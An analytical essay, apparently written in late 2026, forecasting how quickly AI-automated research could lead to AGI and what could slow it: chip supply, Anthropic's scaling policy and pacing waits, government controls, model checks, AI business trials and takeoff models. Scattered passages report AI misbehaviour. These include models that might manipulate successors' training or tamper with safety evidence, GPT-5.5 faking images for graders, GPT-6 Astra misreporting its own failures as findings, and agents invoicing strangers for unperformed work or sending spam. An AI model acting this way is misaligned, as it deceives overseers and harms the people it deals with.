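Data-centre hosts keep their leverage for longer. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) lists agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with Elon Musk's SpaceX. If Anthropic lost half of its chips, it could run only half as many automated researchers and experiments, so six months of research would take about a year. But the hosts have strong reasons to keep the chips running. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), Anthropic has committed about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Amazon is also a large investor in the company. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so no outside host could cut it off.

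Investors have little power over Anthropic in the short run. Huxiu reports that the company had $131.65 billion in cash in the middle of 2026 and made an operating profit in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that a special class of shares lets the founders keep control more or less indefinitely. Investors would matter more over several years, because the company has computing commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

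Investors also might not punish a slowdown. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced that it had delayed its next model, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the delay was short.

### Why suppliers have little leverage over a fast transition

Chip makers could barely slow a six-month transition by refusing new orders, because most of the chips for it would already be installed or in production when it began. Even stopping every delivery on the first day would not delay it much.

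Suppose a company's computing power would otherwise have tripled each year, and that labour and compute have equal weight in research. Its research speed would have grown with the square root of its computing power. Adding up that speed over m months shows how long the same research would take without any new chips:

months needed = (24 / ln 3) × (3^(m/24) − 1)

Under the embargo, six months of research would take 6.9 months, a year of research would take 16 months, and three years of research would take more than seven and a half years. So the same embargo would delay a fast transition by less than a month and a slow one by over four years. The calculation leaves out growth in research labour and the effect of new chips on final training runs, so the exact figures matter less than the large difference between the delays.

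Greenblatt and Mallen argue that if a developer first had to use its AI to expand chip production enormously, it would have to sell the AI's labour across the economy, and everyone could then see how powerful the AI was. The developer would also depend on suppliers such as ASML, and both ASML and the Dutch government could demand a say in what happened next. A developer that could rely on existing hardware wouldn't need their agreement, and might not even have to show them how powerful its AI was.

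### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Laboratory leaders can act fastest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold meant to warn the company when AI is speeding up AI research. The company reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

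The second test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, and at twice the rate it would expect without that contribution. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

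On 2 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later it declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filings and found that Anthropic had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The company had just judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Cotra had already concluded that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on METR's finding that the company's pace had doubled. Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, so outsiders can't check them.

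Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The policy commits it to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also has to carry out ambitious security research, test its models for bad tendencies and publish risk reports for outside review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the company can carry on without waiting for their comments.

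Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own, and it still has to catch up with their safety measures. Neither situation is likely while several companies have similarly capable models and know little about one another's precautions. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but its leaders would decide.

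Anthropic may also detect an acceleration too late. Zinner notes that the company has admitted to noticing a significant one only after it had happened. Benchmark scores measure finished models, and by the time a model is finished, researchers may be well into the next round. Letting the company act on forecasts reduces this problem if the forecasts are good.

### A wait between generations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a more direct limit. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include a "speed limit", under which a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He still considers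 a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

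A fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. If each model is needed to help build the next but must first wait 14 days, a company can complete at most 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait lowers the maximum to six, and a 90-day wait lowers it to four. The 14-day rule would hardly affect a company that produces a new generation every three months, but it would seriously slow one that could otherwise produce one every week.

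The delay is usually shorter than the wait, because the previous model can keep working. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

delay = number of generations × length of wait × (1 − 1/k)

Suppose the new model would double the speed of research. During a 14-day wait the old model does work that the new one could have done in seven days, so the company loses seven days. If the new model is vastly better, the company loses nearly all 14.

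In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. He assumes that AI would need six more generations once it was improving itself, which he regards as optimistic. Six waits would add between 6 and 12 weeks by the formula above. Häggström compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks they need to stop the car, while Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

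Other critics object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and so encouraging others to race.

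The rule would also be easy to weaken. Somebody has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a company could avoid some of the waits by training fewer, larger generations. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, since a tool that finds faults in a training run can help with both.

### Controls on release and controls on internal use

The US government's measures of June 2026 mainly affected who outside a company could get access to its models. An executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New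 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

These events show that a government can act against a laboratory within days. But a company doesn't have to release a model to use it for research. While officials spend 30 days examining the model, thousands of copies could be working on its successor. A ban on sales could even speed up research for a while by freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers, though many customers would probably go back to an older model, which would also need chips. Over time, the lost revenue would make it harder to buy chips.

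Controls on internal use, such as the proposed 60 to 90 days, would directly affect the loop, but they are harder to enforce because the work happens inside the company. Amodei wants laws to require embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, who could see which models were doing which work. Anthropic has started working with some, and he says a White House accord includes a call for similar steps across the industry.

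Congress would have to pass such a law before the transition was over. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to change. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were not well received outside Anthropic.

### How long does it take to trust a new model?

Companies have their own reasons to check a model before it works on its successor. Anthropic warns that models used widely inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether they are safe. A fault that people miss in one generation could therefore be harder to find in the next.

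Such concerns have already delayed Anthropic. Lotz reports that it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, although no security incident had forced it to. Researchers could keep looking for better methods during those weeks, so the delay probably set progress back by less than its full length.

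Thorough checks could take longer than that. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, although it was measuring the pace of research, not deciding whether a model was safe to use. If every generation needed eleven weeks of checks before it could do research, a company could complete fewer than five generations a year, even if training took no time. If each generation also took three months to train, the company could complete about two.

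AI could shorten the checks by reading logs, designing tests and looking for faults inside the model, but people would then have to trust the AI doing the checking. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI produces much of the safety analysis, because a deceptive model might have tampered with it. An older, well-tested model could check a newer one, but it might miss tricks that only the newer model could think of. A careful company might therefore reasonably take longer over each generation while research was speeding up.

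### What competition does to a voluntary delay

Competition pushes companies to shorten these checks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if a model's abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share-sale filing, Anthropic considers having AI improve AI central to its business and expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't do this.

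A company acting alone can delay the first AGI only by as much as its lead. If it is three months ahead and waits for a year, a rival builds AGI three months later than the leader would have. Amodei says the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six 14-day waits could use up most of a three-month lead, which helps explain why Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to require.

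The estimates below are for a transition that would otherwise take six months and six model generations. They assume that every company at the frontier is affected, and that each new model makes research at least twice as fast as the previous model did.

| Measure | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Government access for 30 days before release | About none |
| No new chips | Under 1 month |
| Staff walkout after full automation | Up to 2 months |
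| 14-day wait for each generation | 6 to 12 weeks |
| Loss of half the chips | About 6 months |
| 60-day wait for each generation | 6 to 12 months |
| Eleven weeks of checks for each generation | 8 to 15 months |
| 90-day wait for each generation | 9 to 18 months |

The longer waits could stretch the transition from months to a year or two, but only if rivals waited too. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together, as Quartz (2026) reported. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have since responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf, though praising a proposal is much easier than following it.

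An American agreement would not bind China. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* is more pessimistic, arguing that Anthropic has understated how hard this technology will be to control. Without Chinese participation, an American slowdown could delay the first AGI only by as long as the American lead, and an 18-month wait might well be longer than that.

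## Would automated AI research lead to general intelligence?

If companies and governments let automated research run, it would first produce AI that is better at AI research. AGI would also need the kind of judgement people use in working with customers, patients or crops, though it wouldn't have to do physical labour. The step to AGI could take months if better research quickly produced AI that could learn any job, or years if AI had to learn many jobs slowly, through experience.

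### Why the step might be short

A better learning algorithm is useful in every field. If automated researchers found a way for models to learn from a hundredth of the examples, models would improve at tax law as well as coding. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expects many limitations of current AI, such as its need for far more data than a person, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated, resulting in AI that learns flexibly from all sorts of experience. Erdil mainly doubts an earlier step in the argument, that better AI on a fixed stock of chips would speed up research that much.

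Automated researchers could also work on each gap directly. If a model was a poor accountant, they could collect examples, build a simulated office, write a grader and train the model there. Companies already have human staff do this. With a million automated researchers, a company could do it for thousands of occupations at once.

Patel had objected to this second route a year earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). One example is recognising macrophages, a type of white blood cell, on microscope slides. Developers could easily train a model to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a separate training process for every laboratory and every small task. A job may require a hundred such tasks a day, and human workers are valuable because they can learn them from a little feedback.

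Automation would weaken this objection by making the training cheaper. Saving a biologist an hour a week isn't worth a month of an engineer's time, but it might be worth a few dollars if automated researchers could do the work overnight. Somebody would still have to notice that the task existed, label the slides and decide whether the result was good enough. The second route would therefore work much better if the first had already produced models that need few examples.

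### Who grades the work?

Inventing a training task is easier than grading it reliably. Some of the best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the index as a measure of how often agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work.

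The Center also tested whether AI could replace these judges. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI打工大排行*, the AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold and that of Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

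Training with these judges would reward convincing fakes along with good work. Automated researchers could try to train better judges, but they would need reliable grades for that too. This problem need not stop progress, because people could check a sample of the judgements, and a judge only has to be somewhat better than the model it grades. But progress would be slower and less certain than in a field where a computer can check every answer.

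### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is such a field. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many results about the difficulty of other problems had relied on this hypothesis or a stronger version of it. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude had found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. It was 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

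Like the Navier–Stokes proof, these results show that language models can do more than rearrange known solutions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports results beyond mathematics. The models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But these tasks also give fairly quick and clear feedback, since a device can be tested to see whether it works.

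Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that models can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't yet run a successful medium-sized internet business. Linch concludes from the doubled pace at Anthropic that AI research is more like mathematics than entrepreneurship. If so, companies could automate research sooner than most people expected, but the first automated researcher would also be further from AGI. A very large automated workforce would then be available to work on the missing abilities.

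### Paid projects and office work

AI is also improving rapidly at work that a computer can't grade. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports Anthropic's November figure of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

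The odds of success rose about 27-fold in roughly a year, from about 0.026 to 0.7. If they rose by the same factor again, the score would be about 95% in late 2027. This is a simple extrapolation, and the remaining projects may be difficult in ways the completed ones were not. Part of the earlier rise came from the set-up. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project while the other models had $50. This help is legitimate because an employer could use it too, but a company can't triple the budget every few months.

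新智元 also reports that, unlike in programming, the projects that take people longest are not reliably the hardest for AI. The ability to complete long software tasks is therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to design a building.

Ordinary jobs are less clearly defined than freelance projects, which come with a brief and end with a file. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards used for an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which was not enough for any task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

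In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automated researcher that made this mistake at an AI company could misdirect the next experiments, so automated research also requires some of the abilities that models still lack for AGI.

The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short of the employee standard. But this test understates how much AI can do, because it includes only tasks that AI had not yet taken over. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

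### Businesses run by AI

AI has done much worse at running businesses. In December, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in such roles, published the results of its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The models had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but could not send unsolicited messages.

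| Model | Sales in 77 hours | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, so the losses are weak evidence about how these businesses would have done after a year. In a similar test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models earned nothing in 72 hours, but how they failed is more informative. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time.

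Longer trials have revealed a different weakness, which is that agents forget their own earlier decisions. Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it obtained permits and hired staff competently. But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and in its first weeks it spent more than $16,000 and took in $5,700. An Andon Labs employee explained that the agent forgot old orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could process at one time. At the company's San Francisco shop, another agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

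Better software could presumably fix this kind of forgetting, and automated researchers would have good reason to work on it. Training an agent to judge what customers want would be harder, because the answer comes from customers.

### How the "bear case" has held up

The best-known detailed argument that language models would not generalise enough is Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (early 2025). It predicted that no known way of improving them would lead to AGI. It argued that models are good at problems close to those in their training data but bad at very similar problems outside that data. It also argued that useful autonomy requires staying on course through long, unfamiliar work, and that better models would still go off course, only later.

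| Prediction | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger models would bring only small improvements | Wrong for mathematics and coding, although much of the gain came from reinforcement learning |
| AI would probably not solve mathematics or transform even easily checked fields | Largely wrong, though major problems such as P versus NP remain open |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself would prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong for several computer-checked proofs, though people often chose the problems |
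| More elaborate software around the model would hardly improve agents | Wrong for freelance projects |
| Reinforcement learning would not help much beyond easily checked work | Weakened by the Remote Labor Index, but models are still worse at open-ended tasks |
| Agents would lose their way in long, messy work | Wrong for week-long technical tasks, but still true of running a business |
| AI would raise productivity mostly as a tool | Still broadly true, since people direct most of the work |
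| Current methods would not produce AGI | True so far |

Ruthenis acknowledged possibly being wrong about mathematics, and said that if AI solved it, the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate the other predictions. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has come close enough that the surviving predictions deserve less confidence than they did in 2025. People who aren't sceptics have also underestimated progress. Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of time horizons that looked clearly too conservative by early March.

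The claim about uneven ability has held up better. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart, but when Epoch AI gave it many examples of the house style and asked it to design a graphic in that style, the result was cluttered. A person who could make the chart could probably design the graphic too.

Even if the bear case is right about language models, automated research could still lead to AGI quickly. Ruthenis thought that only a few major insights were missing and that people would need perhaps 5 to 15 years to find them. Automated researchers could search for them much faster, provided they could recognise a promising idea. Ruthenis doubted that they could, but a human-level model would by definition have a good researcher's taste. The bear case is therefore a better reason to expect human-level models to arrive late than to expect a slow transition to AGI once they exist.

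### Learning a skill when results take six months

Hiring is an example of a skill with slow feedback. A manager may need six months to find out whether a new employee works well. Suppose 60% of a chain's hires turn out well, and an AI manager has a new interviewing method that would raise this to 65%. To detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standard, the chain would need about 1,500 hires with each method. A single shop that hired ten people a year would take about 300 years to make those 3,000 hires.

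With many parallel trials, the chain could have all 3,000 results at once. If 1,000 shops each hired three people, it would have its answer after six months, but no number of shops would produce the answer in one. When each improvement builds on the results of the last, the waiting time is

time to learn = number of successive rounds × time until results arrive

Four rounds would take two years. The chain could reduce the number of rounds by testing many methods at once, as long as it had enough vacancies.

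In a simulation, an AI manager could make a million hires overnight. But the simulated employees would behave as their designers or another model expected, so the AI might learn only how to satisfy simulated people. Business simulations have this problem. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ran a simulated vending business for a year and ended with about $15,500 on average. The model's successor sold nothing in Andon Labs' real-world test. The tests differ in length and type of business, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason not to accept simulated success as proof of real skill.

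Existing records would probably help most, because the six months have already passed for the people in them. Large employers have files on thousands of past hires, but they would have to agree to share them, and the files would not show how rejected applicants would have done. Early signs can also shorten the wait. A manager can see within a few weeks that an employee who is late for 17 of the first 23 shifts will probably not turn out well.

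Human managers may hire only a hundred people in a career, and they rely on what they already know about people instead of learning from 3,000 controlled trials. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could study the records and might need only one or two rounds of real hiring, which would take six months to a year. An AI that needed many more examples might need several rounds. Real-world delays would therefore matter much less if automated research first produced better learning algorithms, as Kokotajlo expects.

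Skills that take years to learn would not necessarily delay AGI by years, because AI could practise many of them at the same time, and company staff could start this work before research was fully automated. AI could also reach the TED-AI milestone without a few very slow skills, since the milestone covers only 95% of remote jobs. Confirming that AI had reached it would take longer. Even if an AI learned to hire well entirely from old records, an employer would have to wait six months to be sure that it had.

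Some fields are slower still. A plant breeder may get only one or two harvests a year, and a doctor may wait years to see whether a treatment prevents a disease. But AGI only has to match people who face the same delays, so it could be as good as the best plant breeder without making crops grow faster.

### AGI without a transformed world

So AGI could arrive well before the physical world changed much. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring that change by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would happen in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields by 2028.

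| View | What would happen to physical technology |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Little change while AI improves itself for some months, then centuries of progress within months, weeks or days |
| Slow takeoff | An unrecognisable world within years, after AI has also automated the physical work of making chips and machines |
| No takeoff | Research goes modestly faster, or merely keeps up its old pace |

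All three views assume that AI can already do the intellectual work, so people who agree that AGI would follow a human-level model within months could still disagree about whether it would transform industry in weeks or hardly at all. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but worry little about it hold the third view.

In 2026, AI is much worse at physical work than at intellectual work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings, with self-driving cars the main exception. Progress in simulation is fast. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling two simulated robot arms, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, but gives a median date of 2040 for full automation.

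Slow progress in robotics is therefore a reason to expect the physical world to change more slowly, but only weak evidence against AGI within months. Even if AGI arrived that quickly, factories, power stations and medicines could be much the same on that day as they were a year earlier.

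## How long do forecasters think the transition would take?

Forecasts of the time from a human-level model to AGI range from a few months to many years. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about how quickly automated researchers would first double software efficiency, and whether each later doubling would take more or less time than the last.

### A worked timetable

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, AGI needs software 64 times as efficient (six doublings), and the first doubling takes four months. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, so the other five take 3.2, 2.5, 2, 1.6 and 1.3 months, and the total is about 14.5 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and the total is almost 39 months.

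| First doubling takes | Total if r = 0.8 | Total if r = 1.2 | Total if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 39 months | 18 months | 14.5 months |
| 8 months | 77 months | 37 months | 29 months |

Software that triples in efficiency every year doubles in efficiency every seven or eight months, so a first doubling that takes eight months is close to the pace of recent years. A first doubling that takes one month would be about eight times as fast. Halving the time the first doubling takes halves the length of the whole transition, whatever the value of r.

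The distance to AGI also matters, but mostly when r is low. If AGI took twelve doublings instead of six, and the first still took four months, the total time would rise from 14.5 to 18 months with r at 1.5, and from about three years to more than twelve years with r at 0.8.

The r in this table assumes that research labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. On that basis, Ho and Whitfill's estimates come to between 0.4 and 0.63. Even at 0.63, six doublings would take seven years if the first took four months.

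### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden put ranges on these numbers in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume the company gets no more chips and nobody pauses to check the new models. They run a simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random each time.

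| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r, with a fixed stock of chips | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the value of parallel work | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When p is 0.3, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. In the simulation, r falls as software improves and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible.

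All four ranges involve a good deal of guesswork. Five AI researchers estimated, on average, that automation on this scale would make overall progress about five times as fast. Davidson and Houlden converted this to ten times as fast for software, while their own formula gave 15 times. They settled on a median of eight times, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

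For r, they raised the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to 4 and then lowered it to 1.2, for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson and because they expect returns to get worse over time. The two adjustments nearly cancel, but slightly different guesses could easily have put the median below 1.

To estimate the room for improvement, they compared a training run of 10^28 calculations with the roughly 10^24 that a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. By that comparison, AI training would have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match a person. They then guessed how much more efficiently than a brain a system could learn, which they called a massive remaining uncertainty.

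In about 60% of the simulations, software alone produced more than three years of ordinary AI progress within one year, and in about 20% it produced more than ten years. The chances of the same gains within four months were about 40% and 10%, respectively. Software used to supply half of overall progress, so without new chips, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the earlier pace.

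The initial software speed-up alone gives almost the same one-year results as the full simulation. If that speed-up stayed constant all year, it would have to be sixfold to produce three years of overall progress and twentyfold to produce ten. Davidson and Houlden's range gives a 60% chance that it is more than sixfold and a 17% chance that it is more than twentyfold. Later acceleration in some runs roughly offsets slowing in others. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods, because the initial speed-up has only a 21% chance of being large enough on its own to produce three years of progress in four months.

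The low value of p helps explain why the first jump matters so much. In the worked timetable, lowering r from 1.5 to 0.8 lengthened the transition from 14.5 months to 39. With p at 0.3, the same change lengthens it only from 20 months to 27. The debate has focused on r more than on any other number, but whether r is above 1 may hardly affect the first few doublings.

The simulation also assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, so a shortage of chips never caps the speed of research. If σ were 0.7 and the two inputs had equal weight, research could speed up at most fivefold, which would rule out even the median eightfold jump.

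These odds describe the speed of progress, so forecasting AGI from them also requires an estimate of how far AGI is beyond a human-level model. If it is three years of ordinary progress beyond, the simulation implies about a 60% chance that AGI arrives within a year. If it is ten years beyond, the chance is about 20%. Forethought notes that GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart, as were ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Either would be a large improvement for one year, but nobody has measured how many such improvements AGI would take.

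### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has changed the forecast dates for its milestones a lot. In December 2025, it pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three to five years, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

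By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They disagreed even more about the slow cases. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

Their favourite method extrapolates u − 1, where u is the number of times faster AI makes programmers (an uplift of 1 means no help at all). Kokotajlo put u at 2 in August and assumed that u − 1 would double every five months. An automated coder needs an uplift of about 20, so u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19:

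time needed = 5 months × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, and Lifland and colleagues found the agreement somewhat encouraging.

METR's November report on Anthropic showed that all three forecasts had underestimated how soon AI would speed up progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical level. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

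They now all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, the milestone closest to AGI, before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
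| Extending the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each extra point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

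Most of these methods rely on the same few facts about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if much of it was a single jump, several of the forecast dates would move later. Davidson's estimate of about a year to superintelligence assumes that a software intelligence explosion happens, so it isn't evidence that one will.

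The February date needs particular caution. To get it, Lifland and colleagues ran the old model and discarded every simulation in which AI had not sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Few simulations passed, and in a typical one that did, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the poor judgement that METR and Epoch AI observed in recent AI models. The simulations may have the right speed-up for the wrong reason, for instance if the speed-up actually came from better coding. When Lifland and colleagues also required a May speed-up of 1.2 times, the date moved later.

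The methods that simply extend a trend could also be too slow, because they leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring.

### When automation arrives and how long AGI takes after it

"TED-AI before 2028" combines two forecasts, one for the date of full research automation and one for the time between it and AGI:

chance of AGI by a date = chance of full automation by then × chance that AGI follows in the time left

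Suppose a forecaster gives the SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. This forecaster must think that if the SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI has a 71% chance (0.5 / 0.7) of following before the end of the year. Most of those transitions would take months. Someone who gave TED-AI only a 10% chance could hold the same view of the transition but think the SAR has a 14% chance of arriving in 2027.

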